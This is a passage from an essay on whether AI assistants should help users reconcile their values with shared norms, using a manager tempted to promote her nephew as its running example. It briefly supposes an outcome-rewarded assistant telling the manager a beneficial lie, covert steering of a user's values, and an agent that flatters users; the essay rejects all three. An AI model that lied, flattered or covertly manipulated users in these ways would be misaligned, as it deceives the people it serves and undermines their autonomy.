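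The stories are probably the weakest part of the method, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by showing other participants an equally well-written story about the opposite move. If majorities approved of both, the arrows would mostly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

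In this process, GPT-4 might give the manager a card about repaying the people who made her career possible, and give the colleague one about letting people be judged by their work. Strangers would read about a manager who moved from the first card to the second, and perhaps call her wiser. Their judgment would help her see how her plan looks from outside, but the strangers have lost nothing, and the colleague still hasn't agreed to anything. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts to be really about who wins and who loses, and say their method cannot resolve them. A conflict over a single post with two candidates may well be one of these.

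In 2024 they were training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would like it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which they wrote with a larger group, argued that institutions as well as AI systems need to be aligned with what people value. This made the problem much larger, because a firm that rewards nepotism can still use a model with wise values.

### Drafting a statement for the group

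The Habermas Machine (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to draft a statement of a group's collective view from its members' individual opinions, then refine it over several rounds. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the machine aims for a statement that the group endorses and tries to preserve the minority's criticisms, without pushing people towards the midpoint of a scale.

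This comes closer to consent than the moral graph does. Participants in the moral graph judge whether a fictional person became wiser, which isn't the same as accepting a rule. Here, group members can read a statement and refuse to endorse it. They also belong to the group the statement represents, but a norm may affect people outside that group. If the manager, her sister and her nephew used the machine, they could all endorse a statement about family loyalty that left the colleague no better off.

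A statement can also win support by being vague. The manager and the colleague might both endorse "Promotions should be fair and take people's circumstances into account" and still disagree about the nephew. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize an earlier project, which used pol.is to write principles for a chatbot, for this problem. One principle that gained broad support was that the chatbot should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Before endorsing a statement, a group could apply it to a case to check whether its members agree on more than the wording.

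### An opponent written by an AI

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues are instead interested in disagreements such as those over abortion and immigration, where people's views are part of who they are and coherent moral outlooks support opposite answers. They don't think we should expect, or even want, people to agree about these.

They also distrust opinion change as a measure of success. If someone moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to a chatbot, the change could mean that she reconsidered, got tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded confident.

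Their prototype, CONSIDER, confronts one user with an opposing view. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary that she can correct. Another agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her, including their core values and what they would refuse to give up. A third agent argues from this profile and tries to find out whether the dispute is about facts or which values come first. Other agents then analyse the transcript to identify where the two sides agreed and disagreed, and how willing she was to admit uncertainty.

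Writing the opponent's profile in advance is sensible, because an opponent that made up its position as it went along might drift towards the user's or just contradict whatever she said last.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base the design on John Stuart Mill's defence of disagreement in *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be true, may contain part of the truth, or may at least help us understand our own view better. None of these benefits requires the two sides to end up agreeing.

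Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps users clarify their values. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched, or start to prefer it to arguing with people, which is less comfortable. The agents run on Llama 3, an old model, and can't look anything up, so they can't check the user's facts or offer new evidence. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also worry that language models may offer a narrow range of moral views that only looks diverse.

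A simulated opponent can supply arguments the manager hasn't considered, and she can try out replies without embarrassing anyone. It might also be blunter than the colleague, who has to work with her afterwards. But an opponent built from a summary of her views argues the opposite of her position, which may be a view nobody holds. It would probably argue for merit, while the real colleague might admire family loyalty and be angry only about the hint. Several AI opponents with different outlooks would cover more possibilities, but the manager still couldn't tell which one the colleague agreed with.

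Researchers could test how good the simulations are by having an AI write the objections that a passed-over candidate would make and counting how many match the objections of real ones. Even if they all matched, the AI could replace the colleague only as a source of information. A simulated colleague's agreement to the promotion would not mean that the real colleague had agreed.

### Norms without a hidden goal

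The colleague may never agree. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think it is a mistake to expect that everyone would converge if they understood one another well enough. They trace this expectation to a picture of society as having one deep, perhaps hidden, objective.

Their main example is the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. Roughly, it consists of the wishes we would share if we knew more, thought faster and had grown up together for longer. Yudkowsky imagined religious fundamentalists who are about to build a superintelligent AI and ask themselves what they would say to an atheist in the same position. In his story, each side comes to accept the other's arguments against building its own morality into the machine. Leibo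 and colleagues object that this treats moral disagreement as if it always came from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our better selves would reject.

They think that societies have ways of settling conflicts, such as courts, legislatures and everyday norms, that hold them together despite disagreements no argument will remove. On their account, a norm depends on sanctions, meaning anything people say or do to show approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. Some norms are explicit rules, but people follow others without being able to state them exactly, such as how close to stand in conversation.

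This limits what questioning one person can change. Leibo and colleagues point out that friends and relatives can change what is appropriate between them, for instance by starting to take turns paying for dinner. The manager and her sister could agree that the nephew will build his career without the manager's help. But among strangers, nobody can change a norm alone. If the manager's colleagues tolerate nepotism, they will still tolerate it even if a questioner has thoroughly changed her mind.

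Their account explains what gives a norm its force, but not whether the norm deserves that force. They acknowledge this, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women in their culture do more of the unrewarding tasks at work, partly because others ask them more often. By their definition, if everyone at a firm expects managers to favour relatives, the firm has a norm of nepotism. But that isn't a shared norm, and Habermas's principles help explain why.

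Habermas admits that agreement on a norm doesn't make people follow it. The manager could sincerely accept that relatives should get no favours, and still give in when her sister asks for one. If her colleagues would openly disapprove, she has another reason to refuse.

Leibo and colleagues also want societies to keep the losers of a decision engaged, not only to satisfy a large enough group of winners. The manager and the colleague may never agree about who should get the post, but they might agree that a panel without her on it should decide. The colleague could then think that the panel chose badly and still accept its decision. The manager can find out whether they would by asking them.

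## Should an AI assistant try to move a user's values towards shared norms?

The manager can ask her colleague whether a panel would be acceptable. An AI assistant can usually ask only the manager, so its developers have to decide what it should aim for when she asks it about the promotion. It could help her live up to the values she already holds, or try to move her towards a rule that her colleague could accept too. Philosophers were debating this choice before chatbots could hold such a conversation, mostly in discussions of moral enhancement, which means making people morally better by technical means.

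### Improvement by the user's own values

*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) discusses AI systems meant to improve people's moral thinking. It considers only users who want to improve and who judge improvement by their own values. Such a user may fail to do what she thinks right, misjudge what her values require, or doubt the values themselves. The manager might favour her nephew just to keep the peace with her sister, overrate him because she has known him all his life, or wonder whether family should count at work at all.

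O'Neill and colleagues concentrate on misjudgements. In their example, Flora is deciding whether to eat a chicken that her grandmother has lovingly cooked for her. Flora has regretted overlooking the cook's feelings before, so the assistant reminds her to think how her grandmother may feel if she refuses. An assistant could similarly remind the manager that she regretted an earlier appointment.

This approach is attractive because people disagree about what moral improvement is. O'Neill and colleagues point out that one person thinks it means becoming more compassionate and another thinks it means becoming more devoted to family. An assistant that works from each user's values can help both without deciding who is right.

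But if the manager's core values are badly mistaken, bringing her decisions into line with them could make her behave worse. O'Neill and colleagues accept this, and leave the question of improving people's core values for other work. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, see a dilemma. An assistant that only makes people more consistent and better informed can't improve them very much. If it instead promotes a particular ethical view, people who don't share that view must either do as it says or carry on as before. But those people could also be persuaded by reasons, as Socrates hoped Callicles would be. Volkman and Gabriels also warn against exaggerating the limits of the first kind of assistant, since many people fall short of their own standards and would do better with more clarity.

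An assistant can't work from the user's values alone, because its designers choose which options it presents and in what order. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever confirm that it serves her values rather than someone else's. They also worry about the records an assistant would hold. One with enough information about the manager's values to advise her may also have a record that she considered leaving the family connection out of her memo, which her employer would want to see.

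### Is a Socratic assistant neutral?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object to assistants that take the user's values as fixed. In one such design, the user ranks values from a list and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. If the manager ranked family first, it would recommend her nephew. She wouldn't need to understand why, and if the system broke down, she would reason no better than before. She would also have less reason to question her ranking, since a seemingly reliable machine had just based a recommendation on it.

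Lara and Deckers want the assistant to train the manager's judgement. She proposes an answer, the assistant questions it, and she makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers list six functions for the assistant. The table applies each one to the manager and adds the assumption behind the question.

| Function | A question for the manager | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical support | What makes you think he'll grow into the job? | Her judgement should fit the evidence |
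| Conceptual clarity | Does "best" mean best last year or best in the new post? | She should use the word in one sense at a time |
| Argumentative logic | Would you accept that reason from another manager? | Similar cases need similar answers |
| Ethical plausibility | Do you know that many people would call this unfair? | Other people's opinions are a reason to think again |
| Personal limitations | Have you slept since your sister rang? | Tired people judge worse |
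| Carrying out the decision | Who will tell your colleague? | She has made a decision worth carrying out |

The questions about evidence, meaning and sleep are close to neutral. Someone who puts family first has as much reason to answer them as someone who puts merit first.

The demand for logic favours some moral views over others, because Lara and Deckers want all of a person's judgements to cohere under one ultimate criterion. If she appeals to everyone's happiness in one case and to respect for persons, regardless of happiness, in another, the assistant should ask her for a further criterion that reconciles them. The philosopher W. D. Ross would have declined to give one, since he thought we have several basic duties and no fixed ranking of them. The manager may likewise think that family and merit both matter and that no general rule decides between them.

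One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" It resembles the appeal to majority opinion that Socrates refused to use against Polus. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to make people think harder when they depart from common opinion, not to favour that opinion. But the assistant would never ask this question of a user with conventional values, so it would challenge unusual views more than popular ones.

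Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, says that the assistant, which he calls SocrAI, should be neutral about substantive values, such as loyalty or equality, but committed to procedural ones, such as consistency and respect for facts. He also wants it to train "cognitive" empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help them. The manager might use a virtual-reality headset to experience the announcement from the colleague's chair, although the simulation would be based on a designer's idea of how it feels.

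Lara justifies this addition by saying that a person's moral values "must to some extent be universal", meaning that the person must be able to justify them from a standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. The manager thinks her nephew's interests count for more than her colleague's, so an assistant built on this definition would have decided against her before asking anything. She could answer, as Hare's creditor could, that she isn't making a moral claim, but she probably thinks that loyalty to family is moral. The assistant would be more honest if it told her that it was asking what she could justify to everyone, and let her say whether she cares about that.

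Purely procedural training might also produce clever people who can defend anything. Lara replies that requiring consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts already rules out many popular positions, and he welcomes the variety that remains. His reply seems right but incomplete. Many defences of nepotism overestimate the relative's ability and would fail if checked against the sales figures. But a manager who admits that her nephew is weaker, and thinks the loss is worth it, would meet all three requirements.

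Lara also seems to have changed his mind about trust. He and Deckers had suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality and language resembled their own. Two years later, he rejected such designs because they could make users dependent or easier to manipulate. He was right to be cautious, but a cold manner offers little protection. Cheng and colleagues found no detectable difference between warm and neutral replies that took the user's side.

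### Inspiring the user, or telling her

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also favour a Socratic assistant, because of how people learn from each other. Suppose Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who then relies on his word, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives users moral advice to follow, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about and lets them draw the conclusion.

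They give three reasons for preferring inspiration in moral matters. A person who understands why something is wrong can recognise the same wrong in a new situation, but someone who has only been told that it is wrong may not. People also owe it to their community to do some of the moral thinking themselves. And virtue takes practice, which deferring to a machine doesn't provide. If the assistant simply told the manager to choose the colleague, she might do it and be no better prepared when a friend's daughter applied the following year.

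Asking questions isn't enough to make a machine of the second kind. Landes and colleagues note that an assistant can assert a moral claim by asking a pointed question. A manager who is asked "Are you sure you want to promote your nephew?" can tell what the assistant thinks almost as easily as if it had stated its view. A statement can also inspire her if she treats it as something to examine. Whether she feels free to disagree therefore matters more than the wording, and the designers have to make the assistant credible enough to be worth answering without making it an authority.

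One weakness of inspiration is that it doesn't depend on the speaker being right. In another example from Landes and colleagues, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up her statistics, and she then finds a real mistake. They count this as an advantage for AI, since people can learn from a chatbot that has no understanding of the subject. But Sonja could check her calculations. The man who decided he didn't care about his country's stability after reading a chatbot's account of his values was also inspired, but he had nothing comparable to check.

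Their measure of improvement isn't neutral either. They think that on any account of morality, people improve when they become more willing to sacrifice their own interests for others. The manager may already be sacrificing a good deal for her nephew, including her reputation. She and the colleague disagree about whom she should make sacrifices for, which this measure doesn't cover.

Volkman and Gabriels propose several AI mentors instead of one neutral questioner. The mentors, such as a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, would debate with the user and with one another. The user would be in charge, like the editor of a book that keeps growing. Socrates, they say, was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", and people have made moral progress by arguing with others who held definite views. Science works in a similar way, since each scientist favours their own hypothesis and the others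 look for its faults.

This would help the manager in at least one way, by letting her choose between worked-out positions. A single questioner trained mostly on modern Western ethics might treat her loyalty as a bias, whereas a Confucian mentor could seriously defend it and a Kantian one could explain what was wrong with that defence.

But someone has to choose the mentors. If the manager does, she may consult only the Confucian one, and if the developer does, its selection will influence her just as a single assistant's questions would. The mentors might also differ less than their names suggest if they all ran on the same language model. Volkman and Gabriels would judge success as one judges a philosophy student, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the person says. A manager could meet that standard with a subtle defence of nepotism. Volkman and Gabriels also accept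 that the mentors would make moral decisions harder, which they consider the philosopher's proper job, but a manager who has to fill a post by Friday may not want that.

### Could a personal adviser narrow a person's values?

Personalised advisers raise the opposite worry, that people will change too little. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that someone who reasons with an assistant might change less over the years than she would have alone, so the assistant would "constrict the moral growth of the user".

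Landes and colleagues describe a design called iSAGE that shows how this could happen. Developers would train a language model on one person's ethical views and past decisions to make a "digital ethical twin", which would give that person personal advice. A twin trained on the manager's years of decisions putting family first would probably predict, correctly, that she would favour her nephew. If she followed the prediction as advice, she would add another example to the record. People already tend to think their own values are better than other people's, and the Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* warns that long conversations with an AI can become feedback loops that keep validating a user's views.

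The colleague would also have a twin, which would have learned the colleague's concern for merit and would advise the colleague to complain. Each twin could represent its owner accurately while the two people came to disagree more.

Landes and colleagues nevertheless support iSAGE, because they think it would make people reflect on how their choices fit the person they want to be. The same record could help a Socratic questioner. If the manager objected three years ago when another department promoted the director's cousin, an assistant that remembered this could ask her what was different then. So personalisation seems more likely to narrow people's values when the system uses their past to predict what they will say next than when it uses their past to find conflicts.

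How often either happens is an open question. O'Neill and colleagues raise narrowing as a possibility but report no measurements. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning people to a personalised adviser, a general one or none, and comparing how much their values change over a year. They would also need to find out why some people's values changed less, because someone whose values were already good may have had less reason to change them.

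### A common floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers shouldn't adapt AI to whatever values people happen to have. They want minimum standards that no user or culture can lower. The assistant should try to be competent, meaning that its advice solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It should refuse when it can't help within those limits.

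Above the floor, they want a lot of variety. The assistant should adapt its language, manners and assumptions to the user, and also its advice where reasonable people weigh things differently, such as how much to rely on family in old age. It should not adapt to values that fall below the floor. Their example is help with nepotistic hiring, which an assistant might wrongly offer if developers fitted it to local norms.

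Their evidence includes a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was widespread. But respondents could say this without approving of the practice, and many may have been complaining. Their more relevant figure is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty was never justifiable.

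An obvious objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan admit that their choice belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popular opinion. They judge accuracy by the facts, competence by the results of the advice, honesty by the system's own internal estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules are predictable and apply to everyone alike. This reply is good for accuracy and honesty but weaker for lawfulness, because someone who thinks relatives deserve special treatment is disputing whether rules should apply to everyone alike.

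The floor also leaves the nephew's case partly open. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal, so if the manager wants to promote him, competent advice would help her do that. An honest assistant wouldn't invent achievements for him. The law may let a private firm promote whomever it likes, although a company rule on conflicts of interest might stop her. If she discloses the relationship and the firm has no such rule, her choice could be one of the trade-offs that Kazeev and Phan want the assistant to respect. They acknowledge that people will dispute where the boundaries lie.

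Kazeev and Phan's account of honesty is more useful here. An assistant rewarded only for good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. It might warn the manager that half her team will resign, knowing this is unlikely, because the warning makes her choose fairly. They treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among others, so the fairer result could not justify the lie.

### Refusing to help is different from changing her mind

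Suppose the manager asks for a memo that conceals the family connection. The assistant can decline, say that the director needs to know, and offer to write a version that mentions it. It doesn't have to persuade her that family matters less than she thinks. She can keep all her values and write the memo she wanted herself.

Refusing to help with the concealment limits what the assistant does, and the colleague's interests are enough to justify it, since the colleague would be harmed by the concealment and hasn't agreed to it. Trying to convert the manager needs more justification because it aims to change what she cares about. She can also see a refusal and argue with it, but she may never notice that an assistant has chosen its questions to change her mind.

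Refusing a request and trying to change the user's values can overlap. If every assistant refused to write such memos, managers might gradually come to think of them as shameful. A refusal can also turn into pressure if the assistant lectures the user or withholds harmless help until the user agrees. A developer can still keep the two apart fairly well by having the assistant refuse only the objectionable part, give its reason once, and help with the rest.

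A single assistant may be talking to thousands of managers, so if it tries to change their values and its developers are wrong about what families owe each other, it will spread the same mistake to all of them. This is a reason to hold back even if nepotism wrongs the colleague and the assistant has good arguments against it. One could object that this is too timid, because a friend would try to convince the manager. But her friends disagree with one another, and she knows where they stand. *Limitations of Computational Morality* also points out that people dispute whether moral expertise exists and whether engineers could build it into a machine.

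These reasons count against a hidden or uninvited attempt to convert her, but not against telling her what the colleague might say or arguing the colleague's case if she asks. An assistant can therefore try to make sure that she has considered a shared norm without trying to make her accept it.

### What developers say, and what one of them measured

The January 2026 edition of *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and it rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to the test for steering.

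The constitution also favours conduct that people with very different values could reasonably accept, and mentions the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as useful aids. These passages are about Claude's own conduct and include no instruction to bring users round to the same standard. Respect for a person's own purview is harder to apply to the manager, because filling the post is her job but the decision also affects other people.

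Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on Claude's behaviour and wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the openness but finds the document vague about the company's more specific guidelines, including where they come from and which take priority. He adds that it avoids the question of what happens when loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with the aim of being a source people can trust.

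OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When it announced an earlier edition, OpenAI said its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them "with an agenda". Users and developers can override many of the guidelines within limits OpenAI sets, so the manager may get different treatment from two products built on the same model.

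Such documents state what the companies intend, but a model may not follow its instructions, as the career agent that almost never challenged anyone shows. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had Claude classify about 308,000 of its own conversations from one week in February 2025, all of which involved some subjective judgement. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of them. In 6.6% it reframed those values, acknowledging them and adding another perspective, and in 3.0% it strongly resisted them. Reframing was most common when people wanted advice about their feelings or relationships, a category that might include the manager's conversation.

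Claude strongly supported users' values about nine times as often as it strongly resisted them, but that alone isn't evidence of flattery. If a user values clear writing, Claude has no reason to resist. To judge whether it was flattering users, we would need to know how often it supported a value when doing so could harm someone outside the conversation. Claude also made the classifications, which cover models Anthropic has since replaced and describe the replies, not their effect on users. A user whose values Claude reframed may have reconsidered them or ignored the reply.

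### A procedure for the nephew conversation

A developer could check a transcript for the following steps and count the instances of praise and repeated questions, as in an audit for steering.

1. **State the aim.** The assistant says at the start that it can help the manager work out what she would stand by, and that it will also ask how the decision looks to the colleague. It says that it isn't trying to get her to choose either candidate. A checker can then compare its later questions with this statement.

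2. **Ask permission.** She may have wanted only a well-worded memo. If she says no to questions about her values, the assistant asks none. It helps with an honest memo, and if she wants the family connection left out, it declines that part and says why.

3. **Offer every repair.** The assistant states the conflict in her own words and sets out every repair open to her, from passing over her nephew to denying that there is a conflict. It gives each option about the same space, praises none of them, and varies the order from one user to the next. If she says that her nephew is the better candidate after all, it can ask for her evidence, as it would if she said this of the colleague.

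4. **Mark what comes from the assistant.** Whenever it brings in something she hasn't mentioned, it says so and says why. It might say, "You haven't raised this, but your colleague may feel misled if they expected the post." She can stop at any point and ask where a claim comes from, as Lara recommends. The assistant should also say that it is guessing about the colleague, and suggest that she ask them.

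5. **Accept a refusal to decide.** As Nepal and colleagues recommend, the assistant takes "I don't know" for an answer. It may remind her once that the post has to be filled by Friday, if she has told it so, but it doesn't ask again which way she is leaning. Any summary records that she is undecided.

6. **Ask again later.** If she agrees, the assistant returns to the question after a few days and begins from a different place. It keeps her earlier answer out of sight until she has given a new one, then shows her both, with the questions that led to each. If they differ, it doesn't pick one for her. She can also have the record deleted, since it contains things she might not want her employer or her sister to read.
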